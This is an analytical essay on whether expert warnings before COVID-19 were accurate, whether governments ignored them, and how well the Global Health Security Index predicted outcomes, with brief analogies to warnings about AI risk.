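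Gates had warned that people without symptoms could spread a virus easily, though people often say that nobody foresaw this. It was also a familiar feature of flu. Hallett's table of past epidemics records widespread infection without symptoms in every flu pandemic from 1918 onwards, but not in SARS, and at first not in MERS. Planners therefore thought that flu spread too easily to stop, but that doctors could contain coronaviruses by finding the sick. COVID-19 was a coronavirus that spread like flu, so it fitted neither set of plans.

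The public warnings were also misleading about who would cope badly. Gates wanted to strengthen health systems in poor countries, and the Board wrote that countries without basic health care faced the greatest losses. Poor countries did suffer heavily, and many of their deaths went unrecorded. But these warnings gave a minister in London or Washington less reason to worry than the exercises did. In 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely believed that the country was one of the best prepared in the world, and the GHS Index, published that October, ranked the United States first and the UK second.

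Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that experts warned of a severe pandemic for which the world was unprepared, but much weaker if it means that they described the pandemic that came. The Hong Kong microbiologists were right about the type of virus, Gates about its silent spread and the Cygnus organisers about the trouble in social care, but no single document combined all three.

### Four senses of "ignored"

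Saying that governments ignored the warnings can mean any of four things: the people who could have acted did not hear the warning, heard it but did not believe it, believed it but did nothing, or acted against a different threat from the one that arrived. The record before 2020 has cases of each.

Some warnings did not reach the people who needed them, though Gates's was heard. Fortune covered his talk the day he gave it (Lashinsky, 2015, *Bill Gates on a global epidemic*), and the US Senate's Appropriations Committee, which helps decide federal spending, put a copy of his column on its website. The Hong Kong review, in a journal for microbiologists, probably reached far fewer officials. Governments kept some of the most useful warnings from people who needed them. The body that represents local councils in England learned of Exercise Alice only in the autumn of 2022, through the inquiry.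 Its chief executive told Hallett that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning. The same body obtained the Cygnus report only after someone else went to court in 2020. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (HHS, 2020) became public in September 2020, four months after a freedom of information request to the department.

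British officials accepted that new coronaviruses would appear, but did not believe that one could cause a pandemic. The government's 2019 risk assessment gave a reasonable worst case of 820,000 deaths for flu and 200 for any other new infectious disease, the second figure being based on SARS. An expert advisory committee had cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak, but the health department still used SARS as its only model. Katharine Hammond, who directed the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that there was not realistically the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. Hallett nevertheless calls the omission a fundamental error, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

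Officials also doubted that anyone could halt a pandemic once it had begun. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry this was a failure of doctrine, because the plans assumed that many people would fall ill and did not consider how to prevent it. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought it was also sensible to plan for prevention failing.

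The aftermath of Cygnus is the clearest case of a warning that was believed but not acted on. Ministers accepted that flu was the greatest risk the country faced, and in March 2017 they set up a board to improve readiness. The ministerial committee it reported to had met in February 2017 and never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. No one had been assigned the actions from Alice, and the department never wrote the briefing paper on South Korea.

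Governments have to choose between emergencies, and the no-deal planning had some benefits. Ministers told Hallett that it had given the government 15,000 extra staff who could move to the pandemic response, a better understanding of supply chains and larger stocks of critical medicines. But Hallett points out that the pandemic work was already going to miss its 2018 deadline, so the no-deal planning explains only part of the delay.

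The United States had a similar problem with protective equipment. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of emergency medical supplies, distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air. The government never replaced most of them. In early March 2020, health officials told Congress that the country had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks it might need in a full-blown pandemic. The size of the gap did not surprise specialists, because government researchers had published an estimate in 2015 that the country could need up to that many.

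Governments acted on some of the warnings, but they prepared mainly for flu. Hallett found that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy was written for flu in 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. International preparations also favoured flu. By 2019, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, WHO had secured access to more than 400 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine, the world could make an estimated 6.4 billion doses, and 151 laboratories were monitoring for new strains. Countries had a framework for sharing samples of flu viruses, but none for other diseases that might cause a pandemic.

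Governments made these preparations on expert advice, which complicates the Cassandra argument. Hallett records that experts throughout the Western world regarded flu as the greatest large-scale health emergency, and she accepts that it still is. Tedros said much the same three months before the outbreak in Wuhan. A government that had followed all of this advice would have been better prepared in general but would still have spent much of its money on flu.

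The focus on flu helps explain why the UK had no system it could quickly expand for testing and contact tracing, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* describes as one of the first lines of defence. But it does not explain the shortage of masks or the weakness of social care, because a severe flu pandemic would also have required masks and strong social care. Officials believed the warnings about these problems but did not act on them.

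### Where people did act

Several things that governments and foundations did before 2020 suggest that some of them listened to the warnings. For example, in 2017 the governments of Germany, India, Japan and Norway set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) with the World Economic Forum, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation to fund vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. CEPI had raised $750 million by June 2019, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. MERS was among its first targets, and in January 2020 CEPI was one of the first funders of COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's.

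Research on earlier coronaviruses mattered even more. American scientists working on MERS found a way to hold the virus's spike protein, which it uses to enter cells, in the shape that best trains the immune system. They published the method in 2017, and Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used it in their COVID-19 vaccines. A team at Oxford that had already tested a MERS vaccine in people adapted its design to the new virus. The British regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Board was therefore too pessimistic when it wrote in 2019 that very little progress had been made on vaccines and drugs for respiratory pathogens other than flu.

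Interest in coronavirus research had faded between outbreaks. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, says his team had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials in about 2016 but could not find the money to run them.

South Korea and Taiwan made the most thorough changes. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000. The government then added hospital beds and isolation rooms, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast. It contained a second possible MERS outbreak in 2018. In January 2020 it detected COVID-19 cases early and quickly isolated people who might be contagious. Taiwan used its experience of SARS to expand testing rapidly, trace and quarantine people who might have been exposed, and restrict international travel early. Hallett reports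 evidence that such measures could contain a coronavirus until a vaccine was ready.

Both governments were responding to outbreaks they had suffered themselves. SARS and MERS were warning shots, smaller disasters that can alert people to a larger one, and they seem to have persuaded officials in Seoul and Taipei more than reports and talks had persuaded officials elsewhere. This supports the view that governments can prepare in time, but it gives less reason to hope that they will do so on the word of experts alone. The British health department could have learned from South Korea's experience without an outbreak of its own. In September 2020 it acknowledged that understanding Asian countries' responses more fully might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

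### How much of premise 2 survives

Governments and foundations heard the main warnings, mostly believed them and spent money in response, so the popular version of premise 2, in which experts warned and nobody listened, is false. The premise can still be defended as the more modest claim that most governments did too little. An inquiry that starts from 225,000 deaths will tend to find that more should have been done, so the fairest test is whether governments met standards set before the pandemic.

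Many governments failed to prepare adequately for a pandemic, even judged only by what they knew before 2020. A 2016 exercise showed the British government that its preparations were insufficient, but most of the work to correct this was unfinished when the virus arrived. The American stockpile held a tiny fraction of the masks that government researchers had estimated in 2015 would be needed. Nearly every country had accepted the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that requires countries to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. According to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, only a third had the required capacities as of 2018. Of the 59 countries that had drawn up national plans to close the gaps, none had fully financed its plan.

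Premise 2 therefore holds for most governments, with South Korea and Taiwan as important exceptions. It is strongest for what any severe respiratory pandemic would have required, such as masks, hospital capacity and clear responsibility. It is weaker for mass testing and quarantine, because most experts had not pressed governments to prepare for them on such a scale. It is weaker still for lockdowns, which hardly anyone had raised.

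Not every official failure of the pandemic came from ignoring earlier warnings. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. The government delayed in March 2020, when the virus was already spreading, and could have made the same mistake even with ample stockpiles.

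## The 2019 preparedness ranking and how the top countries fared

Premise 3 of the Cassandra argument is that acting on the warnings would have prevented much of the harm. An obvious test is to compare well-prepared countries with poorly prepared ones, using a measure of preparedness made before the pandemic. The best-known is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. Its top two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, then lost far more people than many countries ranked below them. Critics have since cited the ranking as evidence that preparation made no difference, or that experts could not recognise it.

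### How the index worked

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, made the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research. NTI's *Global Health Security Index* (2019) lists the Open Philanthropy Project, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation as its funders.

The index covers the 195 countries that are parties to the International Health Regulations. Researchers answered 140 questions about each one from published sources, and a panel of 21 experts reviewed the work, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The questions fall into six categories: preventing the emergence or release of pathogens, detecting and reporting outbreaks, responding rapidly, treating the sick and protecting health workers, following international norms, and "risk environment".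 The last covers matters not specific to disease, such as political stability, inequality, infrastructure and government effectiveness.

Each country received a score from 0 to 100 in each of six categories, and its overall score was their weighted average. Detection and response had the largest weights, at 19.2% each. Many questions had only two possible answers, and many were about whether a plan, law or system existed, which is easier to establish from documents than whether it works. A country could lose points if it had a capacity but had never published anything about it.

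NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that national health security was "fundamentally weak around the world" and that no country was fully prepared. The average score was 40.2, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States ranked first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). Thirteen countries scored at least 66.7, which put them in the "most prepared" tier.

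The index therefore included a warning for all countries, but its praise for a few was easier to quote. According to Statista, President Donald Trump cited the index at a press briefing in February 2020 to assure Americans that their country was prepared.

### Early comparisons with the outcome

In April 2020, Guillaume Lafortune's *How much do we know about countries preparedness to respond to pandemics* compared 43 countries' ranks in the GHS Index with their ranks in a new Covid-19 Safety Index, which rated how well countries were coping, and found no correlation. But the Deep Knowledge Group, the consortium that produced the Safety Index, had kept much of its method secret and published only the top 40 places. Six of the 43 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, were not in the top 40, so Lafortune assumed that all six ranked 41st. The other 37 were in the sample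 because the consortium thought they were doing well, which left few countries that were doing badly to compare them with.

Lafortune's examination of individual scores is more informative. The United States scored 73.2 for its health system and Germany 48.2, although Germany had more hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators. Part of the gap came from two yes-or-no questions about whether officials had a system for communicating with health workers in an emergency. The United States scored 100 on these and Germany 0. The United States also scored 100 for infection control and the availability of equipment, despite the shortage of masks in its stockpile. It scored 98.2 for detection, the highest in the world, but the first tests from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and regulators did not approve others until 29 February 2020. By mid-April Germany had tested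 about twice as large a share of its population as the United States had.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It used figures as of 15 May 2020 to rank each country on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then combined the four rankings. New Zealand came first, although the GHS Index had placed it 35th in the world. Australia was second and South Korea third. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last.

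The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that countries placed higher in the index tended to do worse. The tendency was moderate, with clear exceptions such as Australia and South Korea, which were both in the index's top ten.

The data table in the OECD study contains errors. New Zealand has a recovery rate of 124%, which would mean more recoveries than cases, and Poland's case rate is about a hundred times what its place in the ranking implies. The recovery rates for the United Kingdom and the Netherlands are below 1%, presumably because neither country kept a proper count, yet recovery makes up a quarter of the final ranking. These errors don't matter much. Ranking the same 36 countries on deaths per million alone, using the paper's own list, gives a correlation of about −0.40.

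The date matters more, because by the middle of May 2020 the first wave had hit western Europe hard, while much of eastern Europe had hardly begun its pandemic. Slovakia and Latvia came fifth and sixth in the OECD study, ahead of Japan and Germany. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer, comparing index scores with COVID-19 deaths per head. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, which made the index look worse than useless, since higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021, about fourteen months after the first figure, it was −0.55, and the index looked fairly good.

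*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) also found, in a worldwide sample, that countries with higher GHS Index scores tended to have more deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, though the correlation was weak (0.31). The result was much the same for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that WHO runs.

The claim that the top-ranked countries did worst is also exaggerated. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* uses excess mortality estimates from The Economist in which Russia, Mexico, Turkey, India and many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America had higher rates than the United States. The American record was poor mainly compared with other rich countries.

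### Trust and the study of 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, The Lancet, 2022) covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It examined separately how many people caught the virus and what share of the infected died, two outcomes that a death count combines. It used estimates of both from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, which tries to correct for missing data.

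Bollyky and colleagues then adjusted each country's figures for factors that its government could not quickly change. For infections, these included altitude, income and the effect of winter. For the share of infected people who died, they included the age of the population, income, and rates of obesity and smoking. Age was by far the most important of these, explaining about 47% of the differences between countries in how deadly an infection was. Next, the researchers checked whether the adjusted figures were related to 12 measures of preparedness, including the GHS Index and its components. None of them was related to either outcome, and neither were measures of health care capacity.

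Trust predicted infection rates better than the preparedness ranking did. Infection rates were lower in countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted" and where more people had confidence in the government. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 40.3%, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 12.9%. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people who trust the authorities follow their advice, and that people who trust one another expect their neighbours to follow it too. Among richer countries, where vaccines were available, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people. But trust had no relationship with the share of infected people who died.

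The 40.3% figure comes from comparing whole countries at one time, which cannot show that raising trust would lower infections. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and either could be the real cause. The infection figures are also estimates, some very rough. Afghanistan's is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an uncertainty range of 507 to 1,111. Adjusting for geography and income left more than 60% of the variation in infections between countries unexplained.

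### How good preparation can look bad

Richer countries tend to have better plans and laboratories, but they also count their dead more completely and have more old people. These two differences could make a well-prepared country's death figures look worse than a badly prepared country's, even if its preparations worked.

Two hypothetical countries, Oldland and Youngland, each have 10 million people. Oldland has prepared well, and at any age its people are half as likely to die in the pandemic as people in Youngland. Oldland records every death, while Youngland records one in five.

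| | Oldland (well prepared) | Youngland (badly prepared) |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| People under 65 | 8 million | 9.5 million |
| Share of over-65s who die | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of under-65s who die | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| Actual deaths | 12,000 | 9,750 |
| Recorded deaths | 12,000 | 1,950 |

Oldland looks about six times worse than Youngland on recorded deaths. Counting all of Youngland's unrecorded deaths closes most of the gap, but Oldland still has 23% more deaths because it has four times as many old people.

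The remaining step is to adjust for age, which reveals the benefit of preparation. Suppose that in a third country with good records, 1% of people over 65 died and 0.05% of everyone else. At those rates, Oldland would have had 24,000 deaths and Youngland 9,750. Oldland's actual toll was half the expected number, a ratio of 0.5, while Youngland's matched it, a ratio of 1.

The correction depends on knowing how many deaths went unrecorded. If researchers wrongly believed Youngland had recorded half its deaths, they would estimate its toll at 3,900 and its ratio at 0.4. Oldland would again look worse, even after the adjustment for age. Much of the disagreement about the real index stems from similar uncertainty about unrecorded deaths.

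### The re-analysis with corrected deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They divided IHME's estimate of each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had at American death rates for each age group. Before this age adjustment, countries with higher index scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths, but the correlation of 0.11 was not statistically significant. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure.

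Richer countries might do better for reasons unrelated to preparedness, so Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income per head. After that adjustment, a score five points higher was associated with a death ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

In a later paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, the same research group (Ledesma and colleagues, 2024) applied the correction one step at a time to death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case. Using reported deaths, a 10% higher index score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. When the group adjusted for incomplete data, it was associated with a rate about 7% lower, and when they also adjusted for age, about 10% lower. All three results were compatible with no relationship, the last only barely, but the direction changed as it does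 in the invented example.

The 2023 paper overstates its result when it says that its analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness. The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of WHO or The Economist. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates of excess deaths are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets rely too heavily on officially reported deaths, citing a study of bodies in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This is a reasonable argument that WHO's figures are too low, but it does not show that IHME's are right, because in most of Africa and Asia they also come from a statistical model. If such a model estimates missing deaths from a country's wealth or health care, the model itself could produce some of the relationship with preparedness.

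The paper's statistics also have problems. The abstract and the results table give different margins of error for the main result (−0.35 to −0.08 and −0.37 to −0.06). The margin for the test with WHO's data is lopsided in a way that suggests a misprint. More seriously, the researchers ran 57 tests, and because so many tests will produce some apparent findings by luck, they set a strict cutoff of 0.0009 for the probability of getting such a result by chance. After allowing for income, the main result has a probability of 0.0015, which misses that cutoff.

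Nearly all the results that meet that standard come from the risk environment category, especially government effectiveness and social resilience. The only exception is an indicator for cross-border agreements on emergencies. Risk environment was also the only category still related to deaths when WHO's and The Economist's figures were used. The parts of the index closest to the measures recommended in the pre-2020 warnings, such as laboratories, emergency plans and exercises, had a weaker relationship with deaths or none.

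Five of the 2023 paper's eight authors worked for NTI, which makes the index, or for the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for it, yet the paper declares no competing interests. To their credit, they published the test even though its result was unfavorable to them.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. But when the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship mostly disappeared within each group. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among countries at a similar level of development. However, splitting 59 countries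 into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and few poor countries keep monthly death records, so the study provides little evidence about them.

Age also explains less among countries with good records. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of a group of such countries, with a correlation above 0.95 between the rankings before and after. Age therefore helps explain why the United States looked bad next to African countries, but not why it did worse than Australia. Even in the favourable analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the United States had the 41st lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries.

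Geography may explain some of the index's misses. PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. Islands such as New Zealand and Iceland could keep the virus out by controlling their borders, and those that did had less need of the other capacities the index measures.

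### The makers' defence

The index team replied to its critics on 27 April 2020 in GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, arguing that a score of 83.5 had never meant the United States was adequately prepared. The team said the main finding of 2019 was that no country was adequately prepared, which would mean that the pandemic had proved the index right.

The team also noted that the index had recorded serious American weaknesses. The United States ranked 175th of 195 for access to health care and tied for 75th in hospital beds. It scored zero for public confidence in government, meaning that fewer than 25% of Americans expressed confidence. The overall score hid these results because the country scored so well on other measures. The team added that a country must also use the capacity it has, and that a good response needs effective political leadership.

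Defenders of the index also argue that nobody designed it to forecast deaths. Ledesma and colleagues describe it as an inventory of resources and plans, and Bollyky and colleagues, who found no relationship between its scores and outcomes, accept that its purpose was to identify gaps. Many of its questions concern abilities that COVID-19 did not test, such as preventing laboratory accidents and the deliberate release of a pathogen.

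Critics can reasonably answer that people check extinguishers because they expect buildings that have them to suffer less damage. If many fires showed no such difference, the inspection would need to change. Calling a group of countries "most prepared" also invites readers to expect them to cope better. Lafortune accepts that an index cannot anticipate political decisions, but argues that this one was wrong about the health systems themselves because it measured what they had on paper.

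Bollyky and colleagues answer the point about leadership with the examples of Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, which had low scores but also low rates of infection and death after adjustment. If preparedness were necessary and some leaders had wasted it, these badly prepared countries should still have done badly. A high score was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success. The weak point is again the data, since a low estimate for a country such as Burundi comes largely from a model.

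The index's makers have also been inconsistent. After the 2023 re-analysis, the GHS Index website reported that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had achieved lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 does not show that, because it accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. If bad outcomes in 2020 could not count against the index because it was never meant to predict them, good outcomes in later data can't count in its favour. It is more reasonable to treat outcomes as relevant evidence in both cases, though weak evidence about any single country.

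### What later editions changed

The team revised the questions in light of the pandemic and published a second edition in December 2021. It has 171 questions instead of 140 and weights all six categories equally, according to GHS Index's *Methodology*. The new questions cover topics such as laboratory strength, supply chains, government effectiveness, misinformation and the ability to expand testing for a new pathogen.

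The average score in 2021 was 38.9, and no country scored above 75.9 (NTI's *2021 Global Health Security Index Finds All Countries Remain Dangerously Unprepared* (2021)). When the team rescored the 2019 information under the new rules, the average had risen by 0.1, according to GHS Index's *Global preparedness*. Some accounts instead describe a fall from the original 2019 average of 40.2, but that figure came from a different set of questions. Measured preparedness therefore barely changed over two years in which governments spent enormous sums on the pandemic, possibly because most of the money went to the emergency itself and not to lasting capacity.

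The United States still came first. The GHS Index team reports that its score fell, and that the United Kingdom's fell further, with large losses in the health system category. Some of the features that Lafortune criticised remained. In GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021), the country again has perfect scores for communication with health workers and for infection control, which help raise its health system score to 75.2, against a world average of 31.5. Its score for access to health care is 33.5, below the average of 55.2.

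The 2021 edition is also an awkward basis for testing whether preparedness before the pandemic reduced deaths. Researchers gathered its data between August 2020 and June 2021, when governments were already responding and the researchers had some idea of what had mattered. Ledesma and colleagues used this edition for their main analysis, but they got almost the same results with the 2019 edition, which removes most of this concern.

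No later edition covers the whole world, but in July 2026 the project published one for Africa's 54 countries, working with African institutions. GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026) gives an average score of 41.5, up from 32.4 in 2021. Detection and reporting improved most, from 26.2 to 46.2. Brown University School of Public Health's *Africa Health Security Index* (2026) reports that 52 of the 54 countries improved by at least one point. Only the average for risk environment fell, from 43.1 to 41.4. That category had the most consistent relationship to deaths in the COVID-19 studies, so the overall gain may overstate how much safer these countries have become. But Jang and colleagues found that early detection was also associated with lower excess mortality in 2021, so the improvement in detection is encouraging.

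### What the ranking means for premise 3

People have drawn three conclusions from this episode, and they have different consequences for the Cassandra argument.

One possibility is that experts could not measure preparedness. The American scores for testing and equipment are good evidence for this. It doesn't weaken premises 1 and 2, because the experts were right that the world was not ready, and they could be right about that without knowing which countries were least ready. But it does weaken premise 3, because a government that took the warnings seriously in 2015 would have asked experts what to do, and might have spent years earning points for plans and committees that made little difference. For AI, the lesson would be to take warnings of danger seriously but be more sceptical of any checklist used to certify a country or a company as ready.

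Still, parts of an index can be useful even when the index as a whole fails. This one combined 140 answers on topics from vaccination to international agreements, and a few that mattered in 2020 could easily have been outweighed by the many that didn't. The failure of the total score is therefore much stronger evidence against that way of measuring preparedness than against stocking masks.

Another conclusion is that capacity is useless without leadership and trust. Abbey and colleagues credit New Zealand's success to its government's quick response, and contrast it with delay in the United Kingdom. This is plausible, but the statistical evidence on leadership is contradictory. Ledesma and colleagues found that effective government was among the factors most closely associated with lower mortality, while Bollyky and colleagues found that neither effective government nor populist leaders had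 any significant relationship with infections or with the share of infected people who died. The two teams used death estimates from the same institute, so their results probably differ because they adjusted for different factors and defined the outcome differently. The evidence on trust is somewhat better, though it applies only to infections. Ledesma and colleagues found a link between lower mortality and public confidence in government, but none with trust in official health advice after adjusting for income.

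If this conclusion is right, premise 3 can still be true, but "acting" has to mean more than buying equipment and writing plans. Governments would also have needed to earn public confidence in advance, and few of the warnings before 2020 included that advice. Governments can earn it, as Liberia did during the Ebola epidemic when, according to Bollyky and colleagues, it trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and find the sick. But this is slow, and a government that the public already distrusts may get little benefit from heeding any warning, including one about AI. "Useless" is too strong in any case, because a hospital with enough protective equipment can protect its nurses whatever people think of the president.

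The most favourable conclusion for the Cassandra argument is that preparedness helped but the early data hid the benefit. The early comparisons were misleading because they stopped too soon, counted deaths unevenly and often ignored age. If the estimate by Ledesma and colleagues is correct and the relationship is causal, a country ten points higher on the index would have a death ratio 0.42 lower. That is nearly a quarter of the world average, which is large enough to count as much of the harm. With WHO's estimates of excess deaths, however, the benefit is indistinguishable from zero. Even showing that the early data hid the true relationship would not show that the relationship is strong.

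The third conclusion is probably right about the direction of the effect, at least between rich and poor countries, but much of what helped seems to have been good government and national wealth, which no country could have acquired by heeding a talk in 2015. The comparisons therefore don't prove premise 3 as a claim about preparedness in general. They don't refute it either, because almost no country had prepared as the warnings recommended, so the ranking can't show what thorough preparation would have achieved. Premise 3 has better support from particular measures with traceable effects, such as the earlier coronavirus research behind the vaccines and the testing systems that South Korea built after MERS.

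## What one correct warning says about other warnings

Even if experts gave a sound warning about pandemics and governments did too little about it, that does not by itself show that warnings about AI are credible. The AI warnings come mostly from different people in a different field, so the pandemic can support them only as an example of something broader, such as expert warnings of catastrophe. How much it supports them depends on how often warnings of that kind turn out to be right.

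### Selection and base rates

Clarke writes in The Pennsylvania Gazette that he and Eddy began by noticing how often an investigation after a disaster turns up an expert who had foreseen it. Such investigations are a good way to find people who were right, but they can't show how reliable those people are, because they leave out experts who gave equally serious warnings of disasters that never happened. Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the way people gathered the examples largely determined what the examples would show. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of the magazine, made much the same objection in a comment below the article. He wrote that he could set up a blog for every major city, forecast a severe downturn in each, and be right about a few of them without being a genius.

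Clarke and Eddy praise someone who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. Peter McCluskey, who wrote the Bayesian Investor review, says that thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with one company or another, some of them to manipulate the market. As an investor, he ignores most of these warnings because the correct ones look too much like the rest.

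He would need the base rate, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total number of comparable warnings. It can differ greatly from the impression that famous cases give. Suppose experts have given 60 comparable warnings and 6 came true, so the base rate is 10%. If journalists write one book about each of the 6 successes but about only 2 of the 54 failures, someone who reads all eight books will think that 75% of such warnings come true.

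Then the experts give one more warning, and it comes true as a pandemic that kills 22 million people. Everybody hears about it, and the size of the disaster makes it easier to remember, but it is still one success, so the base rate rises only to 7 in 61, or about 11.5%. The reader cannot calculate this rate, because the failures are mostly invisible. If there had been 540 failures instead of 54, the base rate before the pandemic would have been about 1%, and the same eight books could still be on the shelf.

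Nobody knows the real total, which would depend on which warnings count as comparable. Virologists' warnings about viruses, for example, may well have a better record than warnings about new technologies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this ignorance is just as much a problem for people who dismiss AI risk. In 2024 he responded to an argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He says anyone making that argument would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and hardly anyone tries.

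Alexander then applies the same standard to an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who worries about the technology, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander concludes that a single case like this refutes only people who claim to be completely certain. COVID-19 likewise refutes only the view, held by few people, that experts who warn of catastrophe are always wrong.

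He adds that an example should change your mind least when you know the speaker went looking for one that supported their case. People who cite COVID-19 to argue for action on AI have usually done this, and so have people who cite a famous false alarm to argue against it.

### Hindsight and undated warnings

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that a certain outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who were told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

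In 2019 a coronavirus pandemic was one possibility among several, and most specialists thought flu more likely. Anyone who reads the Hong Kong review or the plans for Event 201 today will find it hard to give them only the weight they deserved then. Hindsight also leads us to judge people too harshly when the dangers they warned about never arrived, because those dangers now seem to have been obviously unlikely.

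A warning that gives no date is almost certain to come true if it concerns something that keeps happening. Flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, roughly one every 25 years. If the chance of a pandemic is 4% in any one year, the chance of at least one within *n* years is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. That comes to 18% over 5 years, 64% over 25 years and 87% over 50. A warning without a date, such as the one in Garrett's 1994 book, remains unresolved until a pandemic occurs. It may be an excellent reason to prepare, but anybody with a list of past pandemics could have given it, so its success is weak evidence that the person who gave it has unusual foresight.

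Some writers have tried to predict the next pandemic from the intervals between past ones. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) cites the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who noted in 1976 that flu pandemics occurred every 11 years. It also quotes a 2005 New York Times editorial, which reasoned that after 37 years the world might be "due for another". The 11-year pattern had already failed by then. A pandemic did begin in 2009, which made the editorial look better, but its reasoning was weak because four pandemics over a century are too few to establish a schedule.

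An AI catastrophe has no past frequency at all, so time alone won't vindicate the people who warn of one.

### Flu alarms in 1976, 2005 and 2009

In early 1976 a flu virus similar to the 1918 virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. American officials feared a pandemic by the following winter and budgeted $137 million to vaccinate the whole population. They vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the virus did not spread beyond the base.

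The vaccine did some harm. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the added risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, at about one case per 100,000 people. At that rate, 45 million vaccinations would have caused about 450 cases. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* mentions several hundred cases and a reported 25 deaths, some of which would have occurred anyway. Officials halted the programme in December 1976, and two months later the new health secretary dismissed the director of the CDC, the federal public health agency.

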